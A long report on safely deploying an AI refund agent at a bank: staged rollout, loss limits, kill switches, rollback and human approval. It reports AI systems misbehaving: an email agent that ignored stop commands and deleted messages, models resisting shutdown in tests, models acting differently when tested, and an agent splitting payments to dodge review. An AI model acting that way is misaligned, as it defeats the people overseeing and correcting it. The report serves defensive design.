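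But a faulty agent can work faster than usual. If it gets stuck in a loop and pays 60 refunds a minute, each just under the $200 that it can pay without a clerk, it spends about $12,000 a minute, or $840,000 over 70 minutes. The canary should handle only $12,000 a day. The formula should therefore use the highest speed and value that the controls permit. Knight's router lost about $10 million a minute, so even a very fast response would have left a large loss.

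The canary's daily limit of $15,000 would stop the looping agent after 75 seconds. The limit is also more dependable than the other terms in the formula because it needs only a working pre-action check. Response times are estimates, and they turn out wrong when the engineer is asleep or the alert goes to the wrong team.

A statistical rule can't replace it either. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an algorithm, tested at Uber, that chose the size of each stage so that the estimated chance of exceeding a tolerable loss stayed at 10%. In tests on real data with artificial faults added, the loss exceeded the tolerable level in 12% of trials. That is close to the 10% target, but a bank might not accept a one-in-ten chance of losing more than it can tolerate.

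### Why an average error rate is not enough

Two agents in full service could each get 0.1% of decisions wrong over a thousand days. One might make about 20 scattered mistakes a day, costing $1,200 a day. The other might be right on 999 days and wrong on every request on the remaining day, costing $1.2 million. A 30-day canary would have only a 3% chance of including that day. The loss could be even larger, because an error rate doesn't reflect how much each wrong decision costs. If the agent paid every refund ten times that day, its error rate would be the same, but it would pay out $12 million.

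A cumulative limit on payments works without any estimate of how often bad days occur. If the bad day came during the canary, the agent could pay out no more than $15,000. At full service the limit has to allow ordinary business, so it might be $1.5 million. That would prevent most of the tenfold payments but would not stop 20,000 wrong refunds of ordinary size. Only the share of requests that the agent handles limits the loss from errors at ordinary volume, which is a good reason to keep clerks on part of the work for longer than the error rate alone would justify.

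Daily limits also miss slow faults because they reset each morning. An agent that misdirects 5% of the canary's refunds loses $600 a day, well below the $15,000 limit, but about $25,000 over six weeks. The bank can also set a limit for the whole stage, such as stopping the agent after $2,000 of confirmed wrong payments. Refusals need a separate limit on their number. For example, the agent could be allowed to refuse 50 requests a day by itself, with any further refusals going to a clerk.

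### When the assumptions fail

The formulas for clean records and rare faults assume that each decision is an independent draw from an unchanging process. Real refund decisions break that assumption in several ways.

Errors often share a cause. If a shop labels its transactions oddly, the agent may misread all of them, so 20 requests from that shop tell the bank little more than one would. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

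effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the cases in a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Suppose the 3,000 clean decisions came from 150 shops with 20 requests each. With ρ at 0.1, the effective sample is about 1,030, and the rule of three allows 58 wrong decisions a day instead of 20. With ρ at 1, the effective sample is 150 and the bound is 400 a day.

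The bank can't estimate ρ from an error-free record, because there are no errors whose clustering it could measure. It would have to use mistakes from the offline test or shadow mode. Zhao and colleagues had plenty of data and found that treating repeated visits by the same user as independent produced too many false alarms. They corrected this by dividing users into groups and recalculating the results with each group left out in turn.

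A rule that the agent misunderstands is another common cause. If only 60 of the 3,000 requests concerned cancelled flights, the bank has 60 observations of how the agent handles them, and the agent's error rate on them could still be 5%.

Cases also change over time, so a canary in October is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the weeks after Christmas. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when the data are shifting, they also shift during the period used to compare two versions, and the new version may itself have learned from distorted data. If only the mix of cases changes, and the bank knows how, it can give more weight to results from the types that have become more common. Li and colleagues build this correction into their method. It doesn't work for wholly new types of case, because they have no earlier results to reweight.

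An old record has some value in new conditions, but that value is limited. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of a driverless vehicle with 200 clean test scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised confidence in the vehicle's safety from 84% to 90%, and more would have added little. The limit came from the assumptions about how similar the two settings were, which more driving in the old setting could not improve.

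An unannounced update from the supplier also breaks the assumption, because the clean record then belongs to a different model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, would forbid changes to a version during its canary release and treat each changed version as a new candidate. A bank can apply this rule to a supplier's model only if the contract fixes the version or at least guarantees notice of changes.

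Fraudsters violate the assumption most, because they choose when to act. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that persuades the agent to pay a false claim of $190. While the canary takes a random 1% of requests, about one in 100 false claims would reach the agent, and clerks would see the other 99. At full service, all 100 would reach the agent and bring in $19,000. A sensible fraudster would wait for full service, and preferably until the bank has also raised its limits. This is an inference from incentives, not a measured effect, but it means a low fraud rate in the canary is poor evidence about later fraud. As Li and colleagues note, if a failure rate can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases carry no information about future ones. Models that behave differently when tested would create the same difficulty.

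### Rules for moving up and down

A clean record supports a limited amount of further exposure, and the bank can calculate roughly how much. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this works for aircraft. About a thousand test flights, together with evidence from the design process, can justify the first six months of operation with a small fleet, though they cannot show that the aircraft type will be safe over the hundred million or more flights it may eventually make. Those six months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

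After 3,000 clean refunds, the bank's upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%. If it is willing to lose $2,000 in the next stage, it can afford about 33 mistakes of $60, so it can let the agent handle about 33,000 requests, or 16 days at 10% of volume. If those are clean too, the bound falls to less than 0.01%, and the same $2,000 then covers about 40 days at 50%. These periods are too long if errors cluster, so the bank should calculate them from the effective sample size.

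Before each expansion, the agent should also have worked through the bank's predictable busy periods, such as month-end, and staff should have practiced stopping it. The responsible manager should approve both the error rate at the current stage and the worst-case loss at the next.

Moving the agent down a stage should take less evidence than moving it up, since a mistaken step down wastes only some clerks' time. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes an "error budget". A service with a target of 99.99% availability may fail 0.01% of the time, and once it has used up that allowance, engineers make no changes except urgent fixes until it recovers or a new month begins. A bank could treat the stage's $2,000 the same way and move the agent down a stage when the money runs out.

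| Event | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|
| New model version, supplier update or rewritten instructions | Shadow mode, then the canary |
| New tool, such as bank transfers | Offline test with attacks, then each stage in turn |
| New type of case | Shadow mode for that type only |
| Higher transaction limit or approval threshold | Canary for the newly permitted amounts |
| Marked change in the mix of cases or in the tools the agent uses | No further widening, and more re-examination by clerks |
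| Loss budget used up | Down one stage |
| Backlog in checking decisions | Down to the volume that clerks can check |
| Kill criterion met | Out of service, then the offline test once the bank knows the cause |

The fifth row needs an automatic alert, because nobody will notice gradual change by reading individual cases. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests monitoring how often an agent uses each of its tools and repeating the tests when the pattern shifts. If the refund agent edits twice as many addresses as last month, something has changed, even if every payment still looks normal.

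### What only limits can cover

Some faults are too rare for a canary of any practical size to detect, and the size of the possible loss then matters more than the frequency. Suppose one request in a million makes the agent send the largest payment it can. At full service, this happens about once every 50 days. If the agent could empty an account holding $5 million, the fault would cost an average of $100,000 a day. If the agent could pay no more than $200 on its own, the average would be $4 a day. A 5,000-request canary would almost certainly miss the fault in both cases.

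Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if a vanishingly rare one can do unlimited damage. If the loss from each failure is limited, the expected loss per request is at most that limit times the upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 clean decisions and a $200 limit, this bound is 20 cents a request, or $4,000 a day at full volume.

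Limits work only for harm that can be measured and capped. A cap on payments does not stop an agent from closing an account, reporting a customer for fraud or disclosing someone's address to a stranger. If one such action could do serious damage, the bank should require a person's approval each time or withhold the tool, even if the agent has a long clean record.

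## Stopping an agent and reversing its actions

In the earlier example, staff needed 40 minutes to find the engineer who could cut off the refund agent's access. After the engineer does so, payments may still be queued, and other agents that the refund agent started may still be running. Stopping the agent therefore takes several steps, and none of them recovers money that has already left the bank.

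### The steps of a stop

Suppose the bank discovers at 10:00 that its agent, now in full service, is paying every refund twice. Each payment waits 15 minutes in a queue before it leaves the bank.

The payment system and every other system the agent can use should first reject anything new from it. If staff look for the cause first, as Knight's did, the agent settles another 14 requests a minute. Next, the bank cancels the pending payments. The queue holds payments for about 208 requests, each entered twice, so without this step another $25,000 would go out after the stop, half of it by mistake. The EU's rule for trading algorithms requires firms to be able to cancel unexecuted orders for much the same reason.

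Next, the bank withdraws the agent's credentials, the keys and digital tokens that let it into other systems. Otherwise a restarted copy of the agent, or a thief with a stolen key, could still use them. If the payment system lets only the sender cancel a payment, staff should empty the queue before this step, because they need the agent's credentials to do it. When the bank retires an agent for good, it should also delete the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised identity may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems if a firm only revokes it.

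The refund agent may have started helper agents, such as one that writes letters to customers. If the bank overlooks that helper, the helper will keep telling customers about refunds that the bank has just cancelled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore argues that revocation must cover every credential derived from the original one, including helpers' credentials. But a helper may also work for other teams. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes withdrawing only the authority that came from the stopped agent, so that the helper can continue its other work.

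Staff also have to save the logs before they delete anything, or the bank won't know which customers it paid twice. Finally, they hand the open requests to clerks or an older system so that requests don't pile up at 833 an hour. They include a note of what the agent had already done on each request, because otherwise a clerk might pay someone a third time.

A stop can appear to have worked when it hasn't. Zhu and Wang explain that an acknowledged cancellation shows only that a system accepted the request, and that the end of a program doesn't show whether jobs it had already passed to other systems have stopped. In three of their simulated runs, the controller cancelled a task or withdrew its authority but did not block it at the receiving end, and an action scheduled earlier still went through. The action did not go through in the two runs that included that block. The tests were small and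 used no real outside services, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often. Zhu and Wang propose reporting each stop as complete, incomplete or indeterminate. If a supplier's system doesn't respond, the bank should treat the stop as unfinished.

### Why the stop must be outside the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that the agent lost her instruction to confirm when it condensed the conversation, and that it continued despite repeated commands to stop.

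Those commands were just more text for the model to process. The software that runs an agent's steps usually has its own pause and cancel functions, but these may not be enough either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source packages and found that none fully behaved as its controls implied. Actions still took effect after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout, or happened twice when work resumed. Khan proposes a separate gate that every action must pass through. This works only if the agent has no other route, so a single forgotten connection to the payment system would let it bypass the gate.

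A capable agent might also resist being stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, cites controlled tests in which some models resisted shutdown. A refund agent seems more likely to lose a stop instruction than to resist it, but a block outside the agent handles both cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with.

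Payment networks could block an agent's transactions from outside the firm. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to systems such as Visa or SWIFT could serve as a de facto kill switch. This would stop payments but not other actions, such as sending emails or changing addresses.

The evidence that triggers a stop should not depend on the agent's own reports either. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes tying the kill switch to signals measured inside the model instead of the confidence the model reports. A bank that buys its model from a supplier often cannot see those signals, so it would have to rely on payment records and clerks' checks.

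### Partial stops

The bank often doesn't need to shut an agent down completely. The Singapore document recommends slowing, pausing, isolating or terminating it, depending on how serious the problem is.

| Form of stop | What the refund agent can still do | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limits | Pay up to $50, at five refunds a minute | Unusual volume with no confirmed errors | A real fault continues on a smaller scale |
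| Return to human approval | Propose refunds for clerks to pay | Doubtful decisions on individual claims | It needs many clerks at short notice |
| Read-only mode | Look up transactions and draft case notes | Faulty payments or messages | Wrong notes may mislead clerks |
| Full shutdown | Nothing | An attack, or a serious fault of unknown cause | All the work stops at once |

The bank has to enforce read-only mode through the agent's permissions, because an instruction not to write anything could be lost as easily as Yue's was. It also has to check that it has enough clerks before it relies on human approval, because reviewing every proposal could take all 208 clerks it needed before it had an agent.

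Read-only mode is probably the best first response to duplicate payments. It stops the loss immediately and lets clerks keep using the agent's research. If someone may have taken control of the agent, the bank should shut it down completely, since even read access exposes customers' records.

### When stopping does harm

An abrupt stop can leave a task half done. Suppose a trading agent has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value to protect against a fall in prices. If the firm stops it before the second trade and the market drops 3%, the firm loses $300,000 that the futures would have offset. Citigroup's smaller accident in 2018 similarly left it with only one side of a matched trade. In medicine, stopping an agent that renews prescriptions could leave patients without their medication.

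Older industries also have this problem. Perez describes chemical plants where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut down the equipment in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. Before launch, a firm should therefore define the safe state that a stop must end in. For the refund agent, this might mean that no payments are pending and a clerk has taken over every open request. For the trading agent, it might mean that no orders are waiting and a person or a simple, well-tested program has completed the hedge.

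The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion among members of the consortium, a group from finance, technology and academia that advises the Bank and the FCA. Members discussed whether agents might shorten decision times so much that kill switches, circuit breakers and the usual process of referring problems upwards would struggle to keep up. Some also asked whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system impeded payments across the financial system. Others encouraged the group to consider whether these risks were new compared with those of algorithmic trading.

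These were opinions from a discussion, not findings, and the minutes attribute none of them to the Bank or the members' firms. The worry about payments is mainly an argument against switches that shut down too much. The refund bank should be able to block its agent without closing the payment system that its clerks, and perhaps other banks, depend on. The worry about speed is harder to answer, because it means that a stop must also be able to trigger automatically. At the same meeting, another group of members thought predefined circuit breakers might suit higher-risk uses.

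The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting record that members distinguished failures that spread within minutes of an outage from errors that build up slowly across many firms. The slow errors might show up only when someone compares the firms. A kill criterion at a single bank would miss them, since each bank's own results might look normal.

Sarah Breeden, the consortium's co-chair, said that month that the Bank was considering whether banks need "enhanced recovery" for core systems (Seers, 2026). She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

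### What the bank can reverse

A rollback doesn't recall payments, so the bank has to reverse them separately. In the classical theory of automated planning, summarised in *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the starting state. A bank also needs to distinguish actions by how long they can be reversed and who has to cooperate.

| Class of action | Example | What the bank can do afterwards |
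|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent marks a case as closed | Reopen it |
| Reversible for a time | A refund is waiting in the queue | Cancel it before it leaves |
| Correctable only by a second action | The agent has paid a refund into a customer's account, or emailed the wrong amount | Take the money back, or send a correction |
| Final | A fraudster has received and withdrawn an instant transfer, or a stranger has learned a customer's address | Compensate the victim and try to limit the damage |

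An action can become harder to reverse as time passes. Restoring a customer's old address is simple until the bank posts a new card to the wrong address. Refusing a customer's dispute over a purchase can also become harder to reverse, because card networks set deadlines for disputes. If the bank discovers a wrongful refusal after the deadline, it may have to pay the customer from its own money.

The law often fixes the point at which a payment between banks becomes irrevocable and unconditional, known as settlement finality. After that point, the transfer stands even if the sender made a mistake or goes bankrupt the same day. This protects recipients, who can safely pass the money on. If transfers could be reversed later, one bank's failure might undo payments among many others. After settlement, a bank that has sent money by mistake can only ask for a new payment back, which may require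 the recipient's consent or a court order.

### Correcting a refund paid twice

Database researchers developed a method in the 1980s for correcting completed actions with later ones. A long transaction could tie up records that shorter ones needed. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing it into a sequence of smaller transactions and letting other work run between them. If the sequence fails partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done.

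To issue a refund, an agent might approve the claim, pay $60 and send a confirmation. The compensating steps would undo these in reverse order: send a correction, take back the $60 and reopen the claim. But a customer with a valid claim who received two refunds should keep one, so the bank must reverse only the second payment.

The bank must also find out whether there was a second payment, because one of the two attempts may have failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message alone does not prove that an action failed. The bank should search the payment system for every payment with that request's number. If it finds two, it takes back $60 and gives this correction its own reference number so that the system can reject a duplicate correction. If it finds only one and takes back $60 anyway, the customer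 ends up with nothing.

Compensation doesn't return everything to how it was before the error. If the customer has already spent the extra $60, taking it back could overdraw the account and trigger a fee, which the bank would also need to cancel. A 70-minute fault at full service would create about 970 duplicates, worth $58,000. If the bank recovered nine in ten, it would still lose $5,800 and spend about ten clerk-days handling the duplicates, at five minutes each.

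Engineers have to make sure that compensation happens even when another part of the system fails. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few can make it work correctly when the server crashes. They recommend software that records each completed step, so that after a crash the remaining corrections still run and the finished ones don't run again.

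The bank should write a compensating action for each tool before launch, rather than let the agent work out how to undo its own actions, and should treat the actions of any tool without one as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to choose the correcting action and its details, since the model can invent either. Even a well-written compensating action can do damage if someone else has since changed the same record. For example, if a clerk has already corrected an address, automatically restoring the previous version would replace the correct address with a wrong one.

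Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 publications, which doesn't show how common rollback is in systems in service. The survey recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the bank later discovers that a shop's price list was wrong, it can find the refunds based on that list without re-examining all the others.

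### Delaying what cannot be reversed

Some actions can't be corrected afterward, so they need controls that apply before the agent acts. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from outside effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. For a bank, the rule is to delay an action if a mistake is likely to surface during the delay, and to require approval if a reviewer is likely to notice the mistake.

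The benefit of a delay follows from the earlier bound on losses. If each payment waits in a queue and a stop freezes that queue, the money that has left the bank is at most

speed × value × (time to notice + time to halt − delay),

or nothing if the delay is longer than the other two times together. With 70 minutes to notice and halt, a one-hour delay reduces the $58,000 that could leave at ordinary speed to about $8,300. A two-hour delay reduces it to zero. Customers who expect a refund in a few days would hardly mind, though a delay this short does nothing about fraud that comes to light weeks later.

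Requiring a person's approval costs more. Suppose a five-minute check costs $2.50 and catches 80% of mistakes. If the agent errs on 0.1% of refunds, the check pays for itself only when a mistake would lose the bank more than $3,125 for good. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold falls to $62.50. The bank should therefore send the kinds of case that the agent handles badly to clerks, even when the amounts are small. Relying on the average error rate would let too many irreversible actions skip approval, because the rate is close to 100% on a day when the agent misreads everything. Disclosing a customer's address may also justify a person's approval, even if it costs the bank no money.

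### Will kill switches and rollbacks work for agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will always work. They argue that a kill switch works only if someone has foreseen and specified the events that should trigger it, and an agent working alone in unfamiliar situations will often fail in ways nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken irreversible actions. They criticise the EU's AI Act on similar grounds. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", which they say assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting it is technically feasible.

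The argument about triggers is right that causes are hard to predict, but staff can often monitor for harmful results. Knight's staff didn't foresee the fault in their router, but comparing its incoming and outgoing orders would have caught it. The refund bank can also act on duplicate payments or overturned refusals without predicting their causes. The argument does hold for harms that nobody measures. An agent that misinforms customers about their legal rights might not trigger an alarm for months, so staff also need the power to stop it on suspicion, before any criterion is met.

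The argument about safe states seems correct for actions that cannot be reversed, and no software can overcome it. But the bank can limit how many such actions its agent can take. Delays, approvals and a short list of tools leave the refund agent with few. An agent with a web browser and unrestricted use of a computer can do too many things for anyone to classify in advance, so the objection applies to it almost in full. Restricting it would also remove much of its value, a drawback of oversight that Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge.

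### Who may stop the agent

Giving everyone on duty the authority to stop an agent is not enough if nobody feels responsible for using it. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. Yet Perez recounts how a man fell on one at a station near Boston in February 2026 and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the marked button. He died ten days later. The bank should name a person on each shift who must stop the agent when a criterion is met, and allow everyone else on duty to stop it too.

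Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, the system was not stopped. Among the cases where stopping it was possible, those involving economic harm usually had no one with the authority to act, while those involving agents usually had no technical means of stopping them. The 80% probably overstates the general failure rate, since a system that someone stops in time may never enter an incident database.

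A supplier or a government can also stop a bank's agent without the bank's consent. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A bank whose agent ran on either model would have had to move the agent's work to its clerks or an older system that same day.

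### Drills and false alarms

A drill lets the bank measure its response time instead of guessing. Staff could trigger a stop at a quiet hour, record when the last payment left, and count any actions that took effect afterwards. They should sometimes run the drill with the responsible manager unreachable or a supplier's system not responding. If the halt takes 25 minutes instead of the planned 10, the bank can lengthen the payment delay or reduce the limits until it fixes the problem. Consortium members suggested war games, simulated exercises that explore how systems might fail.

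Most alarms will probably be false, because serious faults are rare. If a circuit breaker trips once a week without cause and the agent has two real faults a year, 52 of 54 alarms are false. To keep staff from resetting the breaker out of habit, as may have happened at Goldman, the bank could require a short written reason for each reset. An outsider could also trip the breaker by flooding the bank with requests, hoping that overworked clerks will approve a false claim.

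### Conditions for restarting

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained when a stopped system may restart.

Before the refund agent restarts, the bank should identify the cause of the fault and test the fix. If engineers can't reproduce the fault, the agent should return only at a rollout stage where the bank could tolerate a recurrence. Staff should also confirm the status of every interrupted payment. Otherwise the agent may repeat completed refunds when it resumes, adding to the duplicates the stop was meant to end. The agent also needs new credentials, so that any surviving copy with the old ones stays locked out.

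Anthropic restored its two models in stages. It first trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, then made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

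## How well human approval works

The estimate of when a clerk's approval pays for itself was based on the assumption that the clerk catches 80% of the agent's mistakes. Most experiments have found lower rates, some of them much lower. This research suggests that the Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of unread warnings with one click was behaving fairly normally.

### Experiments on reviewers

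Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so a bank that used only senior clerks would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

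Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 14 points lower than the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. This gap may overstate the harm from the bad advice, because the second group benefited from good advice and no group worked without advice.

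Approving an agent's action is a somewhat different task, and three experiments from 2026 tested it directly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt approved 55% of the forbidden requests.

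In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. They probably wanted some of the actions they approved, since nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass that the task did not call for.

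The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. Partway through a session, a research firm replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
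| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 members of the public | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted per session | 14% |

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and its testers had none of their own code at risk, so 14% may be too low for someone protecting a real system. The tasks also differ too much to prove that the rarity of bad requests explains the low figure. Still, a clerk who reviews 96 refunds a day from an agent with a 0.1% error rate sees a wrong one about every ten working days. That frequency is closer to what Anthropic's testers saw than to what the volunteers saw, since half of the volunteers' requests were bad.

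### Approval in daily use

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar safeguard, software that warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and wrong doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings. When experts checked the overrides, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because doctors may be right to override many of the warnings.

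The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If 97% of the requests were harmless, that would be the right approval rate. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the two rates are not fully comparable.

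Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This may suit a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but it is riskier for a bank whose payments leave within minutes.

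*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that showed a command without showing what it would do. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often approval prompts prevented it.

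### Why reviewers miss errors

Alert fatigue usually means that people respond less to a warning as they see it more often. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation on more than a million reminders sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the number of patients they saw made no difference, and their response to new reminders did not decline over the months. The number of reminders and repeats within a visit seems to have mattered more than total work or familiarity. Anthropic, however, did find that people caught fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on, from about 17% early on to 5% after 50 or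 more prompts.

False alarms add to the clutter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, acceptance improved.

Doctors respond better to well-targeted warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Prescribers accepted 63% of the alerts overall. They accepted about 96% when the patient had not used such a drug before but only 40% when the patient had, so they seem to have used judgement rather than acted out of habit.

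Time pressure is harder to measure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. People reported that how closely they checked agents depended on time pressure, trust and the stakes. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that they often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight, so a bank can't learn much by asking its clerks whether they check carefully.

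Missing information is probably the easiest cause to fix. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact details of the action to the plain prompt, approvals of forbidden requests fell from 55% to 43%. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered the rate to 33%, and organizing the same facts around the action's consequence lowered it to 24%. With only 20 people per version, the last improvement could be chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt and 33 seconds with the prompt organized around the consequence.

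For the refund agent, a plain prompt might read "Pay $180 to this card?" A better one would add that the customer has already had two refunds for the same purchase and that this payment would bring the total to $540. But more detail can backfire. The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps, and that a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

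### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review.

Suppose the five-minute review still costs $2.50 but catches only half of the mistakes. If the bank loses the full amount of each wrong refund, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of error times the refund amount exceeds $5. That threshold is a refund of $5,000 at an error rate of 0.1% and $100 at 5%. If clerks caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, the thresholds would rise to about $18,400 and $370.

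The number of clerks depends on how many refunds exceed the threshold. Suppose refund sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of $60, so the share above a threshold of T dollars is e^(−T/60). Real refunds may include more large amounts than this assumes.

| Clerks review refunds above | Reviews a day | Clerks needed | Cost a day | Saved a day at 0.1% errors | Saved a day at 5% errors |
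|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (all refunds) | 20,000 | 208 | $50,000 | $600 | $30,000 |
| $50 | 8,700 | 91 | $21,700 | $480 | $23,900 |
| $100 | 3,800 | 39 | $9,400 | $300 | $15,100 |
| $200 | 710 | 7 | $1,800 | $90 | $4,600 |
| $500 | 5 | Less than 1 | $12 | $1 | $67 |

At an error rate of 5%, the $100 threshold gives the largest net saving. Lowering it to $50 would cost another $12,300 a day and save only another $8,800. At 0.1%, every threshold in the table costs more than it saves, so reviewing such an agent's refunds needs a justification other than the average loss from its mistakes.

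The formula leaves out legitimate refunds that reviewers refuse. Volunteers in Hossain's experiment who were shown the consequences rejected 14% of legitimate requests. At those rates, clerks reviewing 10,000 refunds, ten of them wrong, would stop about eight wrong refunds and 1,400 legitimate ones. Clerks who expect most claims to be honest would presumably refuse far fewer, but they might also catch fewer mistakes.

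The timing of checks also affects how long a task takes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when a check during a long task saves more time in rework than it takes up in interruptions. In a test with 48 people, checks at the points calculated from the model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The refund clerk might do best to check that the agent has found the right purchase before it writes to the customer or prepares a payment.

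### Splitting a payment to avoid review

An approval threshold gives people a reason to keep requests below it. Suppose clerks review refunds above $200 and catch half of the false claims. A fraudster who asks for $480 at once gets $240 on average, but one who makes three claims of $160 gets the full $480 if the agent believes them. The agent might also split a payment without any bad intent, for example if it is instructed to settle claims quickly and the review queue is slow.

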